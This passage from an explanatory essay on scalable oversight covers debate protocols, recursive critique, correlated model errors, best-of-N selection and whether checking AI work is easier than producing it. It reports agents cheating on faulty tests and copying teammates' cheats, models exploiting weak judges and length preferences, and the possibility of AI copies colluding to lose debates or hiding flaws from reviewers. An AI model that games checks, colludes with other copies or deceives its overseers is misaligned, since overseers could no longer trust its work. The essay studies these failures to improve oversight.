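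Bob could also give low probabilities to sound sub-claims. To keep him from defeating every honest argument this way, Alice needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main claim has a probability of at most ρ × ε of failing, where ρ is a small number. If a claim depends on what most published studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. If a claim fails when any one of 1,000 clauses is harmful, ρ is 1,000. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it loses some true answers, but instability does not help a false answer get accepted.

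Alice must also know the answers to her own sub-claims, and she can use only a few per step, because the bound on Bob's effort grows about eightfold with each one added. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three coauthors found the error, and a version dated July 2026 corrects it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with random sampling. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it. Bob would object that her argument is too sensitive, and she would lose.

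If the papers rest on further evidence of the same kind, five levels deep, Bob's chance of following a false claim all the way down is at least 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates would give him a 99 percent chance of catching Alice. Checking everything would mean examining 99^5 items, or about 9.5 billion.

In this version, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every question instead of an average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's judgments but no information about how they reach them. Protocols of this kind therefore cannot check long arguments that a single error can overturn, unless someone finds a pattern in human judgment that a protocol can use.

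### Experiments with real judges

The 2018 proposal included one small test, in which the judge was a classifier that identified digits from six pixels of an image, like the one Guan and colleagues later used. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two agents arguing for different digits chose the pixels.

By 2024, language models could hold debates in ordinary English. Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate, and weaker AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Some of this gain came from debaters quoting the story. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, included tasks such as math and coding in which nothing was hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports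 that debate's gains on those tasks were weak or absent. Zhang and colleagues add that the studies of this period found debate better than a single AI adviser when the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made it easy to beat.

Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, another copy said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged the solution. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the second copy improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points and reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the second copy was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and debate had no effect. A single critique worked as well as a full debate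 with rebuttals.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology, and 507 people took part across five experiments. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading an exchange. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, so individual judges were still wrong about two times in five. A single AI adviser left accuracy near 50 percent, which is what guessing would give. When groups voted after a debate and confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

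Among the AI judges in the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Rhetorical tricks can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick may have a smaller effect.

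None of these experiments trained the debaters to win. Such training could make them more honest, or better at fooling the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style math problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. They then trained the same model both to write solutions and to criticize them. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when the judge saw only solutions, and stayed near its peak. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 percent.

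The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes kept the critic from explaining a real error clearly. They expect debate training will usually go wrong this way unless developers restrict the debaters.

### Critiques of critiques

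If a critique is hard to judge, another AI could critique it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that each level of critique is easier than the one below, much as a manager can assess a report without redoing the work behind it.

The first test of this used 32 people and multiple-choice questions. On high school math, people who answered directly were right 66 percent of the time. People who compared and critiqued two earlier answers were right 83 percent of the time. Those who compared two of these critiques were right 91 percent of the time, and those who compared two of the resulting second-level critiques were right 94 percent of the time. Some of this gain comes from the extra work behind each verdict. A simple vote among seven direct answers, which takes about as much effort as the highest level, was right 86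 percent of the time.

The results were less clear when people judged an AI. On harder math questions, people alone scored 44 percent and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63 percent. People who read the model's answers scored 69 percent, those who also read its critiques scored 70, and those who also read critiques of the critiques scored 66. These differences are small for a test of only 64 questions, but they don't suggest that accuracy keeps rising with each added level of critique.

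When models did all the judging, the gains were small. When one of the two original answers was right and the other wrong, Qwen2.5-14B picked the right one 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. When both were wrong, it found the right answer about 1 percent of the time, and further levels of critique didn't help. Newer models are much better critics, but a critic still needs information that the author missed.

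### Shared blind spots

If three checkers each miss 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given error 0.1 percent of the time. If they all miss the same errors, that figure is 10 percent, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Copies of one model have the same training and differ only in the text they are given and in the random choices made as they write.

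Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on standard tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, models that picked among them at random would agree 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, but more accurate models had more similar errors.

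The 2024 study *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* gave 37 models more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. On one question, they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

Voting does little to correct errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. The best three-judge jury was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best judge alone.

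Carro and colleagues gave panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies opposing beliefs about a topic and had them discuss a debate. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 8.6 percent of the time. When the panel included different models, these figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Discussion made the mixed panels more accurate and the panels of copies, if anything, slightly less accurate.

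Debate gives the second copy, Bob, a reason to look for errors, which voting doesn't. It should therefore work better against a lie than against an honest mistake that both copies make. Bob knows what Alice knows, so he can point out an error she is aware of, but not one that neither of them has noticed.

### Cheating that spreads

Copies that can read one another's work may also pick up bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat to pass the test.

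When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats didn't stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests two explanations: agents take acceptance as permission, and the record shows them a method that passes the test. Agents can't have taken a rejected cheat as permission, so the method alone must explain some of the copying.

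The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

These were all programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, agents that almost never cheat alone may cheat in a group, so tests on single agents can't show how a million copies will behave together. The reviewer did far better than the workers, which is a reason to separate the copies that check work from those that do it, and to keep rejected work out of the shared record.

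### Whether the copies would take the same side

Vaid's agents copied one another without planning to deceive anyone, but Yudkowsky objects to using AIs to check each other because he thinks sufficiently capable ones would cooperate against the judge.

Irving and colleagues answer that debate is a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. If Alice gets a false answer past the judge, Bob loses, so he does better by exposing her. This holds even if the two debate repeatedly, but it assumes that they want to win. If both copies cared more about a shared goal than about winning, Bob could lose on purpose.

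There is some evidence that training can overcome bad intentions, at least shallow ones. Kenton and colleagues prompted their model to behave in misaligned ways. Training still made it more accurate, and training with debate worked better than training with the judge alone. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to override than a goal that a model already has, and this model was far from superintelligent.

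Developers could also use a different company's model as the critic. It would have less reason to favor the first model, but models from different companies have similar error rates, which suggests that it would still miss many of the same mistakes.

Chen and colleagues avoid debate partly because it needs proper incentives. A critic in a debate can get a false answer accepted just by staying silent. By contrast, a proof with a single prover can't fail through collusion, and the two-prover proofs that Babai and colleagues studied remain sound even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand.

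## Do more copies make it more likely that a false answer passes?

Debates and interactive proofs deal with one answer at a time, but a million copies of an AI can submit a million answers. If a checker accepts each false answer with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N false answers passes is

1 − (1 − e)^N

If a checker wrongly accepts only one false answer in 1,000 and the copies submit 1,000 false answers, at least one will pass about 63 percent of the time. If they submit 10,000, at least one will almost certainly pass.

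Random tests can make e, the chance that a wrong answer passes, so small that the number of copies hardly matters. Forty runs of Freivalds's test on a matrix product bring e down to 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The chance that any of a million wrong products passes is then about one in a million. Doubling the number of copies roughly doubles that chance, and one more run of the test per answer halves it. The checker therefore needs only 20 more runs per answer to make up for going from one copy to a million.

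The formula assumes that each false answer has an independent chance of passing. But if the checker has a fixed flaw, an answer that exploits it passes every time, so the risk is that at least one copy finds such an answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 paper on reward hacking, points out that this depends on how common such answers are and how many answers the AI produces. If one answer in 100,000 exploits the flaw by accident, a single attempt will almost certainly miss it, but a million attempts will hit it about ten times. Copies that look for flaws on purpose would need fewer attempts.

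### What share of the accepted answers is true

Suppose each copy proposes one answer to a question, 1 percent of the answers are true, and the checker accepts 90 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. With 10,000 copies, it accepts 90 of the 100 true answers and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so about 15 percent of the accepted answers are true. With a million copies, it accepts 9,000 true answers and 49,500 false ones, and the share is still about 15 percent. If people pick one of the accepted answers at random, it is as likely to be true with a million copies as with 10,000.

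The number of copies does affect how often people get an answer at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. The chance of ending up with a true answer is the chance that the checker accepts anything, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are true. Only the first factor depends on N. With the same numbers as above, the results are:

| Candidates | True answer | False answer | No answer |
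|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 84% | under 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% | 85% | 0% |

More copies make it more likely that people end up with a false answer, because people are less likely to end up with no answer at all. Anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one is better off with a single copy in this example. To raise the share of accepted answers that are true above 15 percent, people need a better checker. If it accepted only 0.1 percent of false answers, that share would be 90 percent.

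Even that checker would fail on a question where only one candidate in a million is true, because it would pass more than 1,000 false answers for every true one. Running many copies makes it practical to attempt such questions, so the checker needs a lower false-acceptance rate as true answers become rarer among the candidates.

AI already has a low success rate on open problems in mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. Human experts then evaluated the results and counted 13 conjectures as resolved. Eight of those already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

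*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five AI models 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required formal verification of every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. If Astra had also submitted a wrong proof for each of the other 66 problems to a reader who accepts 5 percent of wrong proofs, about three wrong proofs would have passed, more than the two correct ones.

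### Experiments with repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt at each bug and 56 percent with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43 percent. A fix counted as working if it passed the software project's own tests.

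The results were very different on math word problems, which had no automatic checker. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct got at least one right answer on 82.9 percent of problems with 100 attempts at each, and on 98.44 percent with 10,000. But the right answer still had to be picked out. Brown and colleagues tried majority votes and a model trained to score answers. With these methods, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.50 to 41.41 percent at best. A majority vote chooses the most common answer, so it misses a right answer that turns up once in 1,000 attempts.

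Software tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models keep trying programming problems until a program passed a short set of tests, then ran the passing programs through a much longer set. Many failed, especially those from weaker models. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

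They also accounted for the harm done by wrong programs. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. When the harm was greater, it was sometimes best not to try at all.

In these experiments, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the constant 15 percent, which was for a single question, because Stroebl and colleagues used a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose a model always solves 50 easy problems and never solves 50 hard ones, and the tests accept 5 percent of wrong programs. After one attempt at each problem, the tests have accepted 50 right programs and two or three wrong ones, so about 95 percent are right. After up to 100 attempts at each, nearly every hard problem has an accepted wrong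 program, and only about half of the accepted programs are right.

Iyengar's 2026 study updates both sets of results with data from 26 models. Iyengar found that repeated attempts help less than an average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved math problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96 percent of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

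On one set of programming problems, the short tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. The stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the ones it does write are more likely to pass. Iyengar found a similar effect with judges that give scores, though it disappeared when the pass mark was adjusted for each model. Ordinary tests have no pass mark to adjust. So the false-acceptance rate measured on today's AI may be much lower than the rate for a smarter one, even if people run only one copy.

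### Picking the answer the judge likes best

People often have a judge score all N candidates and use the highest-scoring one, instead of taking any accepted answer. With this method, called *best-of-N* selection, the number of copies can affect the quality of the chosen answer.

Suppose a judge scores answers sensibly, except that it gives one in 10,000 a perfect score for no good reason. Among 100 candidates, the chance that such an answer exists and wins is 1 percent. Among 10,000, it is 63 percent. Among a million, about 100 candidates have undeserved perfect scores, and one of them will almost certainly win. The million copies have then produced an answer of only average quality.

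Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops as N grows. Collecting enough human opinions would have cost too much, so a large model stood in for people, and its scores counted as the true ones. Smaller judges learned to imitate its preferences and then picked the best of n answers. The true score of the chosen answer rose at first and later fell, following the formula

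R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the improvement over an average answer, and log is the natural logarithm. The number d measures how strongly the judge selects, and it grows slowly, from 1.2 for ten candidates to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.6 for a million. The constants α and β depend on the judge. If β is a quarter of α, the true score peaks at about 150 candidates and falls back to that of an average answer at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

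Later work has found that a fall is only one possibility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four: quality can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or get worse from the start. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) showed that the outcome depends on the judge's errors among the answers it scores highest. If very large errors are rare enough, as in a bell curve, quality keeps improving. If they are more common, quality levels off or returns to the average. If the judge's errors are largest on the worst answers, the chosen answer can be worse than a random one.

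They then tested 13 judges on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of judge and task, the answers the judge scored highest were better than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One judge was most accurate when it chose between two programs, and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when it chose among 32. Another did worse than random even with two programs to choose from, and choosing among 32 lowered its accuracy by 17 points.

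These results are reassuring for 32 candidates but not for a million. Gui and colleagues proved that an error confined to a small fraction of the highest scores has little effect until there are enough candidates to reach those scores. A test with 32 candidates would almost never reveal the flaw in the judge that gives one answer in 10,000 a perfect score.

The judge's training also limits how much more copies can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied judges that learn from comparisons, in which someone says which of two answers is better. They proved, for a simplified model, that the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

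√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d, so K is close to log N. Once there are more candidates than comparisons, adding candidates brings almost no further improvement. Doubling the maximum improvement requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 candidates, though a large model again stood in for people. If people had to make the comparisons, their time would limit what a million copies could achieve.

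Developers can reduce the damage by limiting N or by distrusting high scores for unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that results from a more pessimistic selection rule kept improving as N grew, while those from ordinary best-of-N selection improved and then got worse.

### Why reading it again helps less

Each run of Freivalds's test uses new coin flips, so a wrong product that passed the first run is no more likely to pass the second. A person who rereads an argument, however, has the same knowledge and habits as before.

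Suppose a reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognize 5 percent of errors and misses 5 percent of the rest through inattention. The reviewer will miss 9.75 percent of errors after one reading, 5.2 percent after two, and 5.01 percent after three. More readings can't bring the rate below 5 percent. If the copies submit 100 false answers, each with a different error, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99 percent, however often the reviewer rereads them.

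A second reviewer with different knowledge can catch some of the remaining errors, but a whole field can have the same gap in knowledge. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof for 11 years.

AI judges share many mistakes, so asking for more verdicts can increase the share of wrong answers accepted. In Iyengar's study, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised that share from 50.7 to 53.4 percent on math problems. On graduate-level science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, it lowered the share by a quarter. People may vary more from one reading to the next than these judges did, but rereading can correct only the mistakes they don't make every time.

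### More answers than people can read

Suppose 1,000 reviewers each work 2,000 hours a year and take an hour to review an answer. Together they can review 2 million answers a year. A million copies that each produce one answer an hour, 24 hours a day, will produce nearly 9 billion a year, so people will review about one in 4,400.

The economic model by Catalini and colleagues expresses this in two formulas. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is an expert's wage multiplied by the time mistakes take to appear, divided by the expert's experience. That time can be milliseconds for a program error or years for an investment. Computing power appears only in the first formula, so adding more lowers the cost of automation but not of verification.

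In the model, AI work adds to output only if people can afford to verify it, and the rest builds up as hidden risk. Even verified work has diminishing returns, because it has to be combined with human judgment. If the two are weighted equally and human judgment stays the same, a hundredfold increase in verified work raises the total labor input only tenfold. The supply of judgment could also shrink, because AI takes over the junior work that trains people to become experts.

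These are assumptions that Catalini and colleagues did not estimate from data. They also count any check that a machine can run, such as a software test, as part of the automated work. A proof in Lean therefore largely avoids the bottleneck, because people have to read only the statement being proved. The shortage of reviewers affects answers that still need human judgment.

Computer scientists already face such a shortage. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50 and 66 percent in a year. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

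For its 2027 meeting, STOC therefore introduced these rules as an experiment:

- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- An author has to explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but have to disclose it.

STOC's organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, and its public list of submissions has 1,665. That is about 17 for each of the program committee's 99 members, although outside reviewers share the work. AI may not have caused all of the growth, and nobody knows how many of the papers contain errors.

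The limit of five submissions per author means that someone who runs a million copies can submit no more than anyone else. The video also takes authors time that AI can't save, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. This policy saves reviewing time but risks rejecting correct results that their authors can't explain. A clear talk doesn't show that a theorem is true, since someone can explain a false one clearly.

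More papers can also raise the false-acceptance rate. Suppose each hour of reading halves the chance that a reviewer misses an error. After ten hours on a paper, that chance is about 0.1 percent. If the number of papers doubles and reviewers spend five hours on each, it rises to about 3 percent. If the number of false papers also doubles, about 64 times as many get through.

The reviewers could instead read half of the papers, still spending ten hours on each, and reject the rest. No more false papers would pass than before, but half of the correct ones would be rejected unread.

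## Are plans, designs and advice easier to check than to produce?

A conference reviewer can at least work through a proof. Plans, designs and advice are harder to judge on paper, because their worth depends on what happens when people act on them. Nobody knows how to write "this power grid will be safe" as a formal statement in Lean. Points 28 to 30 of "AGI Ruin" are about answers of this kind, for which premise 4 is most plausible.

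In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He mostly lists his disagreements without arguing for them, but he gave examples when a reader asked. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can test general relativity against the known facts far more easily than they could have invented it. Testing whether a quantum computer works takes much less effort than building it, if the tester can run experiments on it.

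In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, like Aschenbrenner, relies on AI assistants to point out suspected bugs, which people can confirm much more easily than find. This is consistent with Leike's 2023 warning about supervising much smarter AI, because here the person has an AI assistant. In an online discussion, Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad proposal for making AI safe, but was fairly optimistic about people with AI help.

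Leike also argued that it is acceptable for a checker to reject good proposals, because more computing power will produce others. If a checker rejects 99 good proposals out of 100, running a hundred times as many copies can make up for it, but no number of extra copies can make up for a checker that accepts bad proposals.

### Knowing what to look for

Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that writing the code for a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly verify that the site works. A visitor can see that the photos load but not whether the site stores passwords safely, and may not think to ask about it.

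John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that most things people want to check are like the passwords. In his view, the hardest part of any skilled work is figuring out which questions to ask, and someone who lacks the skill doesn't know them. He expects that if he studied almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would find it was making his life worse in ways he had never noticed. For example, a badly placed screen makes people bend their necks without thinking about it, and when their necks hurt hours later, they may not connect the pain with the screen.

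One of his examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out the window, and warm outdoor air leaks in elsewhere to replace it. The 11th-century householder would be satisfied with it, and so are many modern buyers, who don't notice the leak. Wentworth and Christiano argued at length about how much the leak matters.

Learning what to check can be most of the work, as a rough estimate from cryptography suggests. In a discussion with Christiano, one commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth as much effort as first discovering the kinds of attack that a good cipher must withstand. If that is right, checking a cipher takes little effort today only because people have already done that earlier work. In a field that a superintelligence had just opened up, nobody would have done it yet, and people would have to learn what to look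 for from experiments or from the AI itself.

Wentworth also thinks complexity theory misleads people here. Questions in NP have short certificates by definition, so they are little evidence of how often real questions do. His example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values. He doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether a proof about them starts from the right assumptions. One commenter replied that the problem is that nobody has specified what to compute, not that the computation is hard. If so, Wentworth has found a real obstacle to checking, but the number of copies doesn't affect it.

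### Easier, but not always easy

In 2024 Wentworth tried to summarize his disagreement with Christiano. His best guess was that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and that people can therefore delegate almost any work. He gave "approximately-zero probability" to Christiano being right about this.

Christiano doesn't seem to have answered, but others who shared much of his view rejected the summary. One wrote, "I don't think this characterization is accurate at all," and added that Christiano thinks it is hard, for instance, to verify whether someone is good at their job. Another commenter pointed out that checking can be easier than producing without being easy. A buyer may miss many of a refrigerator's flaws and still find it much easier to spot flaws than to build a better refrigerator.

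Premise 4 fails if checking an answer is at all easier than producing it. But people who want to act on an answer need checking to be easy enough that they can do it. Wentworth replied that a single property people can't check is enough to cause trouble if their survival depends on it. His examples were whether an AI is deceiving people and whether it is secretly building another AI.

In an earlier exchange, a commenter supposed that 2^200 texts of 10,000 bits (about a substantial paragraph each) would look to a reviewer like promising plans for making AI safe, and that only 2^100 of them would work. An AI picking at random among the promising ones would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking a plan that works. The commenter guessed that 2^150 plans would still look promising after an expert had spent five years on each. Only about one in a quadrillion of those would work, and running more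 copies wouldn't change that share.

Christiano answered that the same reasoning applies to plans written by people, which are not nearly that bad. The figures are invented, and they apply to an author that cares only about seeming right. People who write plans usually start by trying to solve the problem, and an AI might too. Christiano agreed that when a review is short, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work, but he thought this would quickly reverse as reviews got longer and included well-informed critics. Nobody can yet test whether it would reverse for a superintelligence.

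### Programs that halt

Wentworth gives a mathematical example in which producing is easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, though, and a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. Christiano compared the example to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The customer would need a very precise instrument to check a pile that is 6.0000001 inches tall, but can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. For example, the customer could accept only programs in which every loop runs a fixed number of times. Such programs always halt, and a reader can easily see whether a program follows this rule.

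Customers can also ask for information that only the supplier has. For example, a supplier who delivers the product of two 300-digit primes can include the primes, so the customer can confirm what the number is without factoring it.

Many websites already work this way. It's hard to verify that HTML, the code that web pages are made of, is harmless, so these sites make users write in a simpler format that has no dangerous features instead.

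These rules exclude some good work. A customer who accepts only programs with fixed-length loops will reject some programs that do halt. Christiano made a similar point in an interview about an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, but if they refuse every such request, they permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them. For economic policies or power grids, nobody has yet found a format that excludes the dangerous options and keeps most of the useful ones.

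### Code that may hide a security hole

Wentworth objected that sending back doubtful work doesn't protect a customer from a deceptive supplier, because the customer won't doubt that supplier's work. Suppose a contractor delivers a large amount of code to an app developer, who wants to know whether it does the job and whether it has any security holes. In principle, the developer could demand a formal proof that the code does the job and has no holes. But stating exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it, and a security expert would still distrust the proof's assumptions.

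Christiano agreed that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because the attacker can focus on hiding one hole while the reviewer has to search everywhere. But once someone says where the hole is, their claim is easy to check, and if the explanation is hard to follow, they can demonstrate the hole by attacking the program. Christiano looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for an example of a hole that was hard to recognize even then, and said he had never seen one.

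Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would mostly miss such holes if they existed. Christiano replied that, if so, some holes should take 10 hours to recognize and others 100, and people could look for those. This is a good test, though it covers only tricks devised by people.

Another participant raised a problem that Christiano's argument leaves open. If an AI reports a security hole and the developer fixes it, the developer still doesn't know whether the code is secure. A series of confirmed reports is little evidence about whether other holes remain, unless there is reason to think the search would have found them.

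Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He said almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making a mistake carried the same penalty. He thought people could delegate work to AI as long as they had a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

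That depends on how much harm one fraud can do. Suppose each fraud has a 10 percent chance of being caught. A supplier who tries 50 has about a 0.5 percent chance of getting away with all of them, so a customer who can survive a few frauds will almost certainly catch the supplier. But if a single undetected fraud is enough to destroy the power grid for good, the first attempt has a 90 percent chance of doing so.

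### Checking by experiment

People can test many plans without understanding them. Engineers can try a new grid controller in a simulation, then in one town, then in a region, and stop if anything goes wrong. Drug developers similarly move from cells to animals, then to a few volunteers and finally to thousands of patients. At each stage, the checker needs to know what a bad result would look like, but not how the AI arrived at the plan.

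Testing predictions is another way to check an idea without retracing the thinking behind it. In 1915 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure calculated from Newton's physics. Astronomers tested this in 1919 by photographing stars during a solar eclipse. They needed good telescopes and clear skies, but they didn't have to repeat the years of work behind Einstein's theory.

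Running many copies can let wrong theories pass by chance if people test too few predictions. Suppose a million copies each propose a different wrong theory, and each theory has an even chance of getting any yes-or-no prediction right. After ten predictions, nearly 1,000 of the theories will have perfect records. After 30, the chance that any theory still has one is about one in 1,000. The checker also has to record the predictions before seeing the results and count the failures, or the copies could show people only the theories that happened to succeed.

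Small trials can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 percent chance of finding no cases. If 100 million people then take the drug, it will seriously harm about 10,000 of them. A trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, and doctors might not realize the drug had caused it.

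Other harms take years to appear. Food companies sold partly hydrogenated vegetable oil for most of the 20th century before researchers had strong evidence that the trans fats in it caused heart disease. A million copies could perhaps have designed a better study, but the participants would still have taken years to develop heart disease. Better biological theory might predict some slow harms, but people would then have to check the theory.

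Even a clear failure may not show what went wrong. Wentworth imagines a product that is too expensive to test repeatedly and works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. If the product fails, the person who made one connector may never find out whether that connector caused the failure.

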